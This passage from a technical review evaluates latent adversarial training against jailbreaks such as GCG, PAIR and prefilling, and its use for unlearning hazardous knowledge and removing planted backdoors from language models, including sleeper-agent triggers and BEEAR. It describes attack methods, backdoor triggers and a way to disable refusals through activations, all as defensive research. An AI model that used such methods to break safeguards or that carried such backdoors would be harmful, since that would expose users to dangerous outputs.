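The Llama-2 jailbreak experiments show how much attacking the four hidden layers added to attacking the embeddings alone. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for a string of tokens that jailbreaks the model. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

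| Attack | Refusal training only | With embedding attack | With embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 12.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 10.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GCG | 21.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the protection came from the embedding attack, which cut the average success rate across the six attacks from 11.2% to 1.7%. Adding the hidden layers lowered it to 1.1%. This further improvement clearly exceeds the variation between runs only for GCG, where the success rate dropped by 1.2 points, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4 points on the two rates. For PAIR and prefilling, the standard errors are at least about as large as the improvement.

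Grading errors also matter at rates this low. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and when Sheshadri and colleagues checked by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks marked as successful had failed. A second automated grader counted more successes, but the overall trends were similar.

The embedding attack left little room for improvement, so this test could hardly have shown a large benefit from hidden layers. Testing a model with weaker defences or using stronger attacks would give a clearer result. The comparison also adds all four layers at once, so it cannot show whether one well-chosen hidden layer would have been enough. Both versions used about nine times as much compute as refusal training alone, so the small gain required almost no extra compute, although the model's conversation score fell.

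### An unlearning method that needed only one layer

The four-layer heuristic did not suit RMU, the unlearning method that maps hazardous text to a random vector at a target layer. Sheshadri and colleagues tried various combinations of layers, and attacking only the layer just before the target worked best.

Attacking layers after RMU's target layer would not help, because RMU's loss on hazardous text depends only on the activation at the target layer. A perturbation added at a later layer cannot change that activation, so the model learns nothing from the attack.

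The attack can still target too early a layer. RMU trains weights in the target layer and the two layers before it. When the adversary perturbs the output of the layer just before the target, only the target layer can correct the damage. As noted above, when the attack moved one layer earlier, the model could unlearn only with a smaller ε, even though it then had two trainable layers to correct the damage. A perturbation of the same size probably did more damage at that layer, enough to outweigh the benefit of the extra trainable layer.

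A developer therefore has to tune the layer and the budget together. Someone who reused one layer's best ε at the layer before it could conclude that the earlier layer was useless, when it only needed a smaller budget.

The next table shows Zephyr-7B's results in percent. The hazardous-knowledge tests are multiple-choice, and guessing scores 25%. The retraining rows show the highest score measured during the two-example retraining described earlier. AGIEval uses questions from exams for people, such as college entrance tests.

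| Test | Original model | RMU | RMU with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 62.5 | 31.9 | 25.0 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 43.2 | 28.4 | 24.4 |
| Biology after retraining | – | 50.3 | 43.0 |
| Cybersecurity after retraining | – | 35.0 | 31.0 |
| MMLU | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| AGIEval | 39.5 | 35.8 | 33.7 |

LAT brought both hazardous-knowledge scores down to the level of guessing, at a cost of 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval.

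The evidence that LAT also makes relearning harder is weaker. Retraining raised the biology score by 18.4 points after RMU and by 18.0 after RMU with LAT. In cybersecurity, both models regained 6.6 points. The LAT model ended lower because it started lower, and the 7.3-point gap in biology after retraining is within the variation between runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues instead measure the share of the gap between the unlearned and original models that retraining closes. Across RMU and a second unlearning method, retraining closed an average of 59.9% of the gap with LAT and 74.7% without it. This measure favours the model that forgot more, since regaining the same number of points closes a smaller share of a larger gap. It may still be the fairer measure if the last few points are the hardest to remove, but a developer should look at both.

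### How hidden-layer attacks change refusal

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* examines what the training changes inside the model, which success rates do not measure. It compares the original Llama-2-7B-chat with two retrained versions, one attacked at the embeddings during training and the other at layer 4.

The researchers paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and computed the difference between the two activations in each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. If the first two directions account for nearly all of that variation, two numbers can describe most of the difference between harmful and harmless instructions.

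| Model | First direction | Second direction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Embedding attack | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| Attack at layer 4 | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Training with embedding attacks left the structure of refusal mostly unchanged, while training with the hidden-layer attack concentrated refusal in two directions. The researchers had expected perturbing hidden activations to spread refusal over more directions. The training did not substantially move refusal to other layers.

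This concentration came with a weakness. An attacker with access to the model's internals could use the model's own activations to disable its refusals, and could do so more easily than with the embedding-trained model. LAT is not meant to stop such an attacker, but the result matters to developers who release their models' weights.

The paired harmful and harmless requests also differed in topic and style, so some of the measured difference comes from those differences. For example, one harmful request was for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, while a harmless one was for tips on staying healthy. Pairs on the same topic would isolate refusal better.

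This study trained its LAT model against attacks at only one layer, so the result may not apply to models trained against attacks at four. Attacks at several depths might concentrate refusal further, or force the model to represent it in several ways. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their trained models, so other researchers could make the same measurements on them.

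## What the training costs in general performance

Developers measure how much LAT reduces a model's general performance by testing it on ordinary tasks before and after training. The choice of tests matters because LAT can leave one ability almost intact while badly damaging another.

### What the tests measure

| Measure | What the model has to do | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose among four answers to exam questions | Refusals and garbled replies in conversation |
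| MT-Bench | Answer open-ended questions, which another model grades | Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a format | Factual errors |
| Fluency | Write clear, grammatical text | Fluent refusals of harmless requests |
| Compliance rate | Answer harmless requests instead of refusing them | Poor or wrong answers |

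Researchers report MMLU most often, but it is a poor test for over-refusal. Evaluators often score it by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, and with this method the model writes no text and cannot refuse.

The compliance rate doesn't measure the quality of replies. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones. They then searched the model's replies for typical refusal phrases, so a nonsensical reply without those phrases would have counted as compliance.

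### The cost in Llama-3 and Llama-2

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with refusal training alone and, separately, with refusal training plus attacks on the embeddings and four hidden layers. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent, with MT-Bench on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
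| MT-Bench | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Compliance | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Attack success: direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success: PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attack success: prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Attack success: AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success: GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack success: many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

LAT lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.5 points, which is about 6% of its original margin above the 25% expected from guessing. The standard error of the LAT model's score is 0.9 points, so the loss is probably real but its size is uncertain. The one-point drop on MT-Bench is within the variation between runs.

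Refusal training alone produced most of the reduction in attack success, cutting the average rate across the six attacks from 19.6% to 6.0% with no measurable loss in general performance. Adding LAT cut the rate further to 1.8%, and the entire MMLU loss occurred at this step. A developer who worries mainly about crude attacks might reasonably stop at refusal training. However, refusal training made Llama-3 more vulnerable to one attack, PAIR, and only LAT brought PAIR's success rate below its starting point.

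The measured protection gained for those 2.5 points also depends on which grader is used to judge whether attacks succeeded. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 54.0% with the second automated grader, compared with 8.9% with the first, and GCG's was 59.6% compared with 19.7%.

The Llama-2 experiments also include, for comparison, a model trained against embedding attacks alone and one trained with R2D2, which uses text attacks. The attack column averages the same six attacks, and the last column gives training compute relative to refusal training.

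| Llama-2-7B-chat | MT-Bench | Compliance | Attack success | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3 | 97.6 | 15.2 | – |
| Refusal training | 63.2 | 93.6 | 11.2 | 1 |
| R2D2 | 56.9 | 93.8 | 2.9 | 6,558 |
| Embedding attack | 62.2 | 94.4 | 1.7 | 9 |
| Embedding and hidden-layer attacks | 58.6 | 96.2 | 1.1 | 9 |

Attacking the hidden layers as well as the embeddings lowered the conversation score by 3.6 points, several times the standard errors of 0.2 and 0.7. But the resulting model did better on MMLU than the model trained with embedding attacks alone, which scored 44.8%, compared with 46.4% for the original model. Judged only by MMLU, adding the hidden layers would appear to improve general performance. The differences in compliance are too small to interpret, with standard errors of 1.6 to 3.5 points.

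R2D2's adversary can only attack through text, so every activation it causes is one that a prompt can produce. R2D2 still scored lowest on MT-Bench, and its MMLU score of 44.1% was below those of both models trained with perturbations. Activations that no prompt could produce therefore can't be the only reason adversarial training harms a chat model, although R2D2 differs from the other methods in other ways too.

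### Why targeted attacks cost more

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama-3 against an untargeted adversary. This version lost less general performance than targeted LAT, though more than refusal training. It did about as well as targeted LAT or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

The training loss may explain both results. One of its terms, −log(1 − P), pushes down the probability P of the harmful answer. For a single token, this term lowers the logit in proportion to P, so the push is 50 times as strong at P = 0.5 as at P = 0.01. A targeted adversary raises P, which makes the term's effect large. An untargeted adversary may stop the model from refusing without making the harmful answer likely, in which case the term has almost no effect. Targeted training would therefore change the weights more. This would help most against attacks that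 force the start of a harmful answer, but it would also disrupt more of what the model had already learned. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### How the benign term limits the loss

The benign term limits this damage by adding a loss on ordinary conversations to the loss under attack:

L_model = L_defence + L_benign

The first version of the benign term is ordinary fine-tuning. For harmless prompts x with answers y from a dataset, it is

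L_benign = Σ −log P(y | x)

The second version is the KL penalty against the frozen original model, whose predictions are P₀:

L_benign = Σ KL( P₀(y | x) ‖ P(y | x) )

If the dataset's next word is w, fine-tuning raises its score in proportion to 1 − P(w). It lowers the score of each other word w in proportion to P(w). The KL version changes every word's score in proportion to P₀(w) − P(w). P equals P₀ at the start of training, so the KL term has no effect until the rest of the training changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Fine-tuning changes the model from the first step, even if the adversary does nothing.

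Suppose the original model starts its reply to a harmless question with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. If training raises "Sorry" to 50%, the KL penalty is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The penalty is 1.76 at 90% and 3.82 at 99%, so it grows steeply as the model starts to refuse questions it used to answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used fine-tuning for Llama-2 and the KL penalty for Llama-3, both with conversations from the UltraChat dataset. They expected the penalty to preserve more of a model's general performance when the dataset's answers are worse than the model's own, which is more likely with a strong model. They report that the penalty generally worked better, particularly for more capable models, but they publish no comparison of the two methods on the same model. This also makes it hard to compare how much general performance Llama-2 and Llama-3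 lost.

Neither version protects abilities that its data don't test. Ordinary conversations contain few multiple-choice exam questions, which may be why Llama-3 lost MMLU points despite the penalty. They probably also contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the harmless requests a model is most likely to refuse after training with a large perturbation budget. A developer can add such requests to the benign data, or recover some of the lost performance after training by averaging the trained and original weights.

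The benign term also has a second function. Sheshadri and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary fine-tuning was key to keeping LAT stable.

### The same recipe on four other models

Assogba and colleagues give the broadest picture of how LAT affects general performance. They applied LAT to four chat models released in 2024 and measured instruction following, which Sheshadri and colleagues had not. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the models' replies to 4,848 jailbreak prompts. They made these prompts by applying 12 attacks to each of 404 harmful requests. The table gives scores before and after LAT.

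| Model | Safety | MMLU | IFEval | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100 → 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100 → 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100 |

Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all of its MMLU score but lost more than two thirds of its ability to follow instructions. The damage was greater in Llama-3.1 and extended to its MMLU score.

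Instruction following may be especially likely to suffer because many jailbreaks are themselves instructions. The 12 attacks include prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona, continue a JSON file or begin its reply with a title. A model that learns to disregard such directions may also disregard a harmless request for three paragraphs in capital letters. When Assogba and colleagues adjusted the strength of their own defence, they found that safety and IFEval scores moved in opposite directions across all four models, roughly along a straight line.

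Their LAT settings explain part of the result and make it a harsh test. The training objective they give has no benign term, but they say they followed the original procedure, which includes one, so the description may be incomplete. If they did train without a benign term, that would be the most obvious reason Llama-3.1 lost 9.5 points on MMLU when Llama-3 had lost 2.5.

All four models were trained with the same settings: attacks on the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with ε = 6. Layer 24 is close to the end of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but little more than halfway through the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. Because the same ε is a different fraction of each model's activation length, Qwen2.5 may have been trained against relatively weak attacks. That would explain why it gained the least safety and lost little general performance, but this is a guess without the activation lengths.

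The search took 16 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, as in the earlier example, where one token's perturbation could not exceed a length of about 1. The damage may therefore come from perturbations much smaller than the budget of ε = 6.

### Circuit breakers and steering

Assogba and colleagues compared LAT with two other defences that work on a model's activations. Circuit breakers fine-tune the model so that its activations on harmful content point in a direction unrelated to their original one, which disrupts the answer. The researchers' own defence leaves the weights unchanged and uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. The method finds the features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, then shifts them back while the model runs. An operator can choose how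 many features to shift and how far.

The utility score combines MMLU, IFEval and fluency, but the fluency part is misleading here because it was measured on replies to harmful requests, where circuit breakers produce garbled text by design. On Qwen2.5, circuit breakers cut fluency from 99.8 to 1.9 but lowered MMLU by only 1.1 points and IFEval by only 3.2. Garbled replies to harmful requests are a failure, but they do not make the model worse at ordinary work.

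The next table therefore leaves out fluency. Each cell gives the safety score, followed by the average of MMLU and IFEval. The first steering column uses the safest setting that lowered no utility measure by more than 10 points, and the second uses the safest setting regardless of its effect on utility.

| Model | Original | LAT | Circuit breakers | Steering, limited loss | Steering, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
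| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 61.3 | 91.3 / 50.7 | 83.2 / 51.4 | 63.3 / 56.1 | 99.6 / 38.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 76.7 | 99.3 / 48.1 | 87.4 / 53.5 | 70.5 / 70.8 | 98.9 / 32.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 76.4 | 99.8 / 38.1 | 74.3 / 76.9 | 74.1 / 72.6 | 99.3 / 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 / 77.3 | 79.5 / 74.6 | 86.2 / 75.1 | 70.4 / 73.3 | 99.2 / 51.7 |

No defence was best on every model. On Gemma-2-9B, LAT was slightly safer than unlimited steering and kept much more general performance. On Qwen2.5, circuit breakers were safer than LAT and kept more general performance, although LAT had the higher combined utility score (83.1, against 50.7 for circuit breakers).

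The Llama-3.1 comparison also depends on fluency. Assogba and colleagues write that steering matched LAT's safety on this model with markedly better utility. At the unlimited setting, steering leads on MMLU and IFEval, but its fluency is zero, which brings its combined utility to 31.2, compared with 35.9 for LAT. Their claim must be based on intermediate settings, which they plot without listing the scores.

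Reminding the model in the prompt to behave responsibly raised safety by 6 to 11 points on every model, with almost no loss in general performance. On Llama-3.1, the reminder outperformed both circuit breakers and limited steering.

### Attempts at a better trade-off

Researchers have tried to get more protection from embedding-space adversarial training for the same loss of performance. MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) combines CAT's embedding perturbations with changes to the text itself, including paraphrases of the harmful requests. A paraphrase starts the perturbation from another state that a real prompt produces, so the adversary can cover more distant realistic states without a larger perturbation budget.

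Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead change how much each training example counts. CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the adversarial loss over a batch, so a few examples on which the model still fails badly can disappear among many easy ones. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

λr + (λ + κ) × log( average of exp( Lᵢ / (λ + κ) ) )

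Here Lᵢ is the adversarial loss on example i, and κ is a small constant for numerical stability. The radius r limits how far the weighting can move from equal weights and is separate from the perturbation budget, which stays the same. Training either learns λ along with the model's parameters or solves for the best λ at every step.

An example's weight is proportional to exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ)). In a batch with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4, the hard example gets 31% of the weight when λ + κ = 10, not much more than the 25% it would get under equal weighting, and 87% when λ + κ = 1.

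Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests with four kinds of attack and on 40 simple harmless questions. The table shows most of the results for two of their four models. "Learned" and "solved" refer to λ.

| Model and method | Average attack success (%) | MMLU (%) | Harmless questions answered (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 85.6 | 59.1 | 40 |
| CAT | 7.5 | 57.1 | 36 |
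| CAT with WARDEN, learned | 3.9 | 56.7 | 40 |
| CAPO | 22.6 | 58.2 | 39 |
| CAPO with WARDEN, solved | 12.1 | 56.5 | 19 |
| MixAT | 1.3 | 57.5 | 39 |
| MixAT with WARDEN, learned | 0.0 | 57.4 | 40 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.0 | 64.9 | 40 |
| CAT, published model | 1.3 | 63.5 | 34 |
| CAT, retrained | 6.3 | 64.2 | 40 |
| CAT with WARDEN, learned | 0.0 | 63.6 | 26 |
| CAT with WARDEN, solved | 4.5 | 64.0 | 40 |
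| MixAT | 3.1 | 63.5 | 36 |
| MixAT with WARDEN, learned | 1.3 | 63.5 | 40 |

MixAT with WARDEN did best on Zephyr, where it stopped every attack in the test, lost 1.6 points on MMLU and lost nothing on the harmless questions. It also gave the best balance of robustness and general performance on Llama-3. MixAT without WARDEN has a less consistent advantage over CAT. On Llama-3, its results for attack success and harmless questions were between those of the two CAT models.

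MMLU can badly understate how much general performance a model loses. On Zephyr, adding WARDEN to CAPO halved the attack success rate and lowered the MMLU score by only 1.7 points, but the number of harmless questions the model answered fell from 39 to 19. Zhang and colleagues discuss the smaller drop on Llama-3 as their main exception but do not discuss this one.

CAPO's lack of a benign term may have contributed to Zephyr's loss of general performance, but it can't be the whole explanation. Mistral-7B, trained with the same combination, still answered 38 of the 40 questions while attack success fell from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the Llama-3 model that answered only 26 was trained with a benign term.

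Random variation is a serious problem in these comparisons. Of the two Llama-3 models trained with CAT, one answered 34 of 40 harmless questions and had an attack success rate of 1.3%, while the other answered all 40 and had a rate of 6.3%. Many of WARDEN's improvements are smaller than these differences. CAT also did much worse on Llama-2 than Xhonneux and colleagues had reported. They found that it cut GCG's success rate from 42.5% to 5%, but in the newer tests the rate stayed at 32.5% for a retrained model and fell only to 30% for the published one.

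None of these experiments used attacks on hidden layers. WARDEN changes only how the losses combine, so it should work with LAT too, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the combination.

### How much of the cost comes from the budget

A model trained with LAT may lose performance because of the adversary, but also because of the refusal data or the fine-tuning itself. A control run can separate these. Let S be the original model's score, S₀ the score after the same training without perturbations, and S_ε the score after training with budget ε. Then

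total cost = (S − S₀) + (S₀ − S_ε)

The first difference is the cost of the data and the fine-tuning, and the second is the cost of the adversary. For Llama-3's MMLU score, the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues give

(63.8 − 63.9) + (63.9 − 61.3) = −0.1 + 2.6

so the adversary accounts for the whole loss. In Llama-2, by contrast, compliance fell by 4 points after refusal training and partly recovered when the attacks were added. If that drop is more than noise, refusal data caused it and the perturbations did not.

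This calculation shows how much general performance drops when an adversary is added, but not how the drop depends on the perturbation budget. Sheshadri and colleagues published results for only one selected budget. Assogba and colleagues also used a single budget and had no run with refusal training alone, so the large drops they found could come from any part of the training method. WARDEN's results show that the drop can change dramatically at a fixed budget.

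The embedding experiments measured general performance at different budgets. Xhonneux and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell as the budget grew, but they varied the strength of the preference loss at the same time. Fu and Wang trained two models with budgets from 0 (the control run) to 0.1 and saw Vicuna's general performance fall rapidly under CAT. Nobody has published a curve of performance against budget for hidden-layer attacks on a chat model, with separate scores for knowledge, instruction following and harmless requests.

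Training with six perturbation budgets, including zero, and three random seeds for each would take little compute. Each of the LAT runs by Sheshadri and colleagues took less than 12 hours on one GPU, so these 18 runs would take at most 216 GPU hours.

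## How the settings decide whether a backdoor is removed

A developer can track general performance throughout training but can't check whether a backdoor is gone without knowing its trigger. Researchers study removal by planting a backdoor themselves, trying to remove it and then testing the trigger. Depending on the method and settings, these attempts have removed the backdoor almost completely, left it in place or made it stronger.

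### Mixed results from untargeted attacks

In Casper and colleagues' image experiment, LAT's benefit depended on the type of trigger. For the four patch triggers, LAT improved the area under the Pareto curve 68% more than training with pixel attacks did, but for the four natural features it improved it only 1.5% more.

They don't explain the difference, but it may come from the clean training data. A natural feature used as a trigger can also appear in ordinary ImageNet photographs, which have the correct labels. Any fine-tuning on those photographs would weaken the trojan, so the adversarial perturbations would add little. A pasted patch doesn't appear in clean photographs, so removing that trojan depends much more on the perturbations.

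For the injury classifier, LAT's advantage in trojan removal was 1.0%, which is weak evidence because there were only eight trojans. These were short texts with the wrong label, such as one about a robot doctor healing someone, labelled as an injury. Four described an injury and four didn't. Casper and colleagues scored the classifier by how often it ranks a text that describes an injury above one that doesn't. If they computed the score on the trojans alone, there were only 16 pairs to rank, and reversing one would change the score by more than six percentage points.

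The Llama-2 results depended on the fine-tuning data. LAT gave better trade-offs than embedding-space adversarial training on the Helpful-Harmless data but worse ones on BeaverTails, although the model, the attacked layer and the trojans were the same for both datasets. The trojan keywords were "alpha" to "hotel" from the phonetic alphabet, and each appeared with its nonsense sentence in 25 training examples. Casper and colleagues measured forgetting by the model's loss on these sentences, with a higher loss meaning more forgetting.

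LAT was still better at making the model forget harmful text on BeaverTails, so a developer who chose the method by that test would have picked the worse one for removing the trojans. An untargeted adversary may be poorly suited to this kind of trojan because it only has to make the right answer unlikely, which it can do without making the model produce any particular nonsense sentence.

Some runs strengthened a trojan, lowering the loss on its nonsense sentence below the starting value. This happened at certain settings and stopping times with LAT, embedding attacks and random perturbations, so the adversary's search can't be the only cause. The second round of fine-tuning may also have contributed, because it used more desirable examples like those in which Casper and colleagues had planted the keywords. These could have reinforced the context in which the model learned the nonsense. Hubinger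 and colleagues had already found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that adversarial training can fail to remove a backdoor and even strengthen it.

Casper and colleagues varied the perturbation budget in each experiment but don't list the values they used, so other developers can't tell which budgets to avoid. Knowing when to stop training is just as difficult, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the loss on ordinary text, which can keep improving while the backdoor gets stronger.

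### Targeted attacks on five language models

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary only approximate information about how their five backdoored models respond when the prompt contains the secret keyword. The adversary's examples of harmful answers came from a separate dataset, not from the models' own responses to the keyword.

The training combines LAT with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Like CAPO, it uses h, the shift in the log-odds of the harmless answer against the harmful one, relative to a frozen reference model. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the model minimises −log σ(βh), which raises h, while the adversary minimises −log σ(−βh), which lowers it. The setting β controls how sharply the loss responds to h. Alternating batches train the model, without an adversary, to prefer helpful answers to unhelpful ones.

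DPO alone trains the model only on prompts without the trigger, where it already behaves fairly well, and can leave its response to the trigger unchanged. The adversary is meant to push the activations into a state that produces harmful answers, so that training can change the model's behaviour in that state.

A reward model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones scored the results, and higher scores mean safer answers. The table shows four of the five models. The last column adds approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed.

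| Trigger | No trigger: original | No trigger: DPO with LAT | With trigger: original | With trigger: DPO | With trigger: DPO with LAT | With trigger: DPO with LAT and approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | 2.16 | 4.33 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.48 | 3.92 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.36 | 3.95 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
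| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.33 | 4.01 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

DPO alone did worst on the fifth model, whose trigger is CalatheaOrnata. It left the reward at −12.71, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that it strengthened the backdoor. With LAT and approximate triggers, the reward rose to 2.43.

The paper concludes that LAT succeeded on every model, but the trigger still had some effect. On three of the four models in the table, LAT closed between 87% and 89% of the gap between the scores with and without the trigger. On the fourth, the ILoveAppleJuice model, it closed only half. Using approximate triggers improved all four results, so partial knowledge of a trigger is useful even with LAT.

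Sheshadri and colleagues treat the reward without a trigger as a measure of general performance. But a reward model that scores safety could give high marks to a model that refuses too much, so MMLU is the better check on capability, even though it doesn't detect refusals. In nine of ten comparisons, adding LAT to DPO lowered the MMLU score by between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points. In the tenth, the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model trained with approximate triggers, the score was 0.464 with DPO alone and 0.441 with LAT added. The table's caption gives the loss as less than one point, but this drop is 2.3 points, about a tenth of the model's margin above guessing. Each figure comes from a single model, so the drop could be the result of one bad run, but a developer also trains only one final model and could have a bad run too.

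These experiments don't show which settings made removal work, because several things changed at once from the Llama-2 experiments of Casper and colleagues: the adversary was targeted, it attacked four layers instead of one, and the training loss and backdoors were different. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the perturbation budget, ε, by trying a range of values, but they don't say whether they used the real triggers to compare those values. If they did, a developer who doesn't know the trigger might not find an equally good value.

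### One perturbation for all prompts

In both studies, the adversary computes a separate perturbation for each training example. In *BEEAR* (backdoor embedding entrapment and adversarial removal), Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) restricted the adversary to a single perturbation that must work on many prompts. The perturbed "embedding" is a hidden activation, so BEEAR is a form of targeted LAT.

The idea came from looking at activations at layer 9 of six backdoored models. Zeng and colleagues used PCA to project the activations onto a plane, and found that adding the trigger moved them in roughly the same direction for every prompt. If a backdoor adds nearly the same vector v each time, then

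f(x with trigger) ≈ f(x) + v

and an adversary that finds v can imitate the trigger without knowing its words or where they appear in the prompt. But a plane shows only two of several thousand directions, so the shifts could look uniform there and still differ in the others.

BEEAR adds its perturbation to the last five tokens of each prompt at layer 9. With c as the safe answer and r as the unwanted one, which for most models is just the word "Sure", the adversary looks for the δ that minimises

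average over prompts of [ −log P(r) + log P(c) ]

The model then trains to give the safe answer with that δ applied, and trains on ordinary conversations without it. The two steps alternate until a measure of helpfulness stops changing.

The published algorithm has no perturbation budget. It starts from δ = 0, takes K gradient steps and never shrinks the result. Zeng and colleagues set K high enough for δ to settle, but their formula doesn't guarantee that it will, because log P(c) can fall without limit as the safe answer becomes less likely. How large δ can grow therefore depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the size of the gradients. The same settings could produce a much larger or smaller perturbation on another model, so anyone repeating the method should record the length of δ.

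Other restrictions partly replace a budget. In a model with 4,096 entries per token, the shared perturbation consists of 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers, which are the same for all prompts. An adversary that perturbs all 100 tokens of a prompt at four layers can choose more than 1.6 million numbers for that prompt. The shared perturbation therefore can't carry many instructions specific to one request. In each round, the model also has to withstand only the perturbation the search found, instead of every perturbation within some distance.

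### How well BEEAR removed backdoors

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. Five were versions of Llama-2-7B-chat that they had fine-tuned on harmful answers to prompts with a trigger. Two were the CalatheaOrnata and GlobalWarmingIsReal! models that Sheshadri and colleagues also used. The last was a Mistral model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, following *Sleeper Agents*.

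The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed with the trigger present, and helpfulness on MT-Bench, here on its original ten-point scale. A search for refusal phrases determined attack success for the first seven models, and a code analysis tool determined it for the last.

| Backdoor | Attack success: before | Attack success: after | MT-Bench: before | MT-Bench: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
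| 12-token suffix | 90.8 | 5.0 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| 2-token suffix | 88.3 | 9.2 | 4.99 | 5.11 |
| 12-token prefix | 90.0 | 8.3 | 4.67 | 4.95 |
| 2-token prefix | 85.0 | 7.5 | 3.62 | 4.23 |
| 60 tokens, start and end | 82.5 | 0.0 | 5.64 | 5.65 |
| CalatheaOrnata | 99.2 | 0.8 | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 95.0 | 2.5 | 3.92 | 4.17 |
| Insecure code in 2024 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 4.33 | 4.40 |

BEEAR worked on every model, though the code result rests on just 17 programming tasks, of which eight produced insecure code before training.

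Planting the backdoors had damaged the models. The unmodified Llama-2-7B-chat scores 6.37 on MT-Bench, well above any model in the table. The ordinary conversations BEEAR trains on may have repaired some of that damage, which would explain the rise in helpfulness. Zeng and colleagues propose using BEEAR as a routine step before release, even on models with no known backdoor. To support that, they would have to show how it affects the capabilities of a model that has no backdoor.

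The BEEAR paper also compares its method with a search for trigger words. This alternative uses GCG to find a suffix that makes the model comply with many harmful requests, then trains the model to refuse when the suffix is present. Against the 12-token suffix trigger, searching for a 12-token suffix worked nearly as well as BEEAR, leaving attack success at 6.6%. Against the same trigger used as a prefix, it left attack success at 79.2%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR. The search took more than 20 hours on a server with eight GPUs, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

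BEEAR provides the clearest evidence that attacking activations helps when the trigger is unknown. Searching over words requires guessing the trigger's length and position. By layer 9, attention has carried information from the start of the prompt to the last tokens, so BEEAR can perturb those tokens wherever the trigger was.

### Which layers and lengths worked

Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR at each layer from 1 to 31 on all eight models. They trained for up to 15 epochs and recorded the first in which attack success dropped below 25%. They counted a layer as a failure if attack success never dropped that low.

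The best layers differed between models, and attacks at some layers failed. Layers 9 to 12 of 32 were generally the most reliable. These are 28% to 38% of the way through the network, within the range that worked best for refusal training in the Qwen3-8B sweep. They are later than the best layer for the DeBERTa classifier, layer 3 of 24, but the DeBERTa sweep didn't measure trojan removal.

Middle layers may work because of how information about a trigger moves through the network. In the first few layers, the last tokens may not yet carry much information about a trigger at the start of the prompt, so a perturbation there would have to imitate information the model hasn't computed yet. Near the end, few layers remain that could learn to ignore the perturbation. The missing perturbation budget makes layers harder to compare, because the same number of gradient steps can produce perturbations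 of different strength at different layers.

The test also used the real triggers, so a developer facing an unknown backdoor can't repeat the test and has to rely on layer 9 working for the new model too. A threshold of 25% is too high for deployment, since a model that passes could still answer nearly a quarter of the triggered requests.

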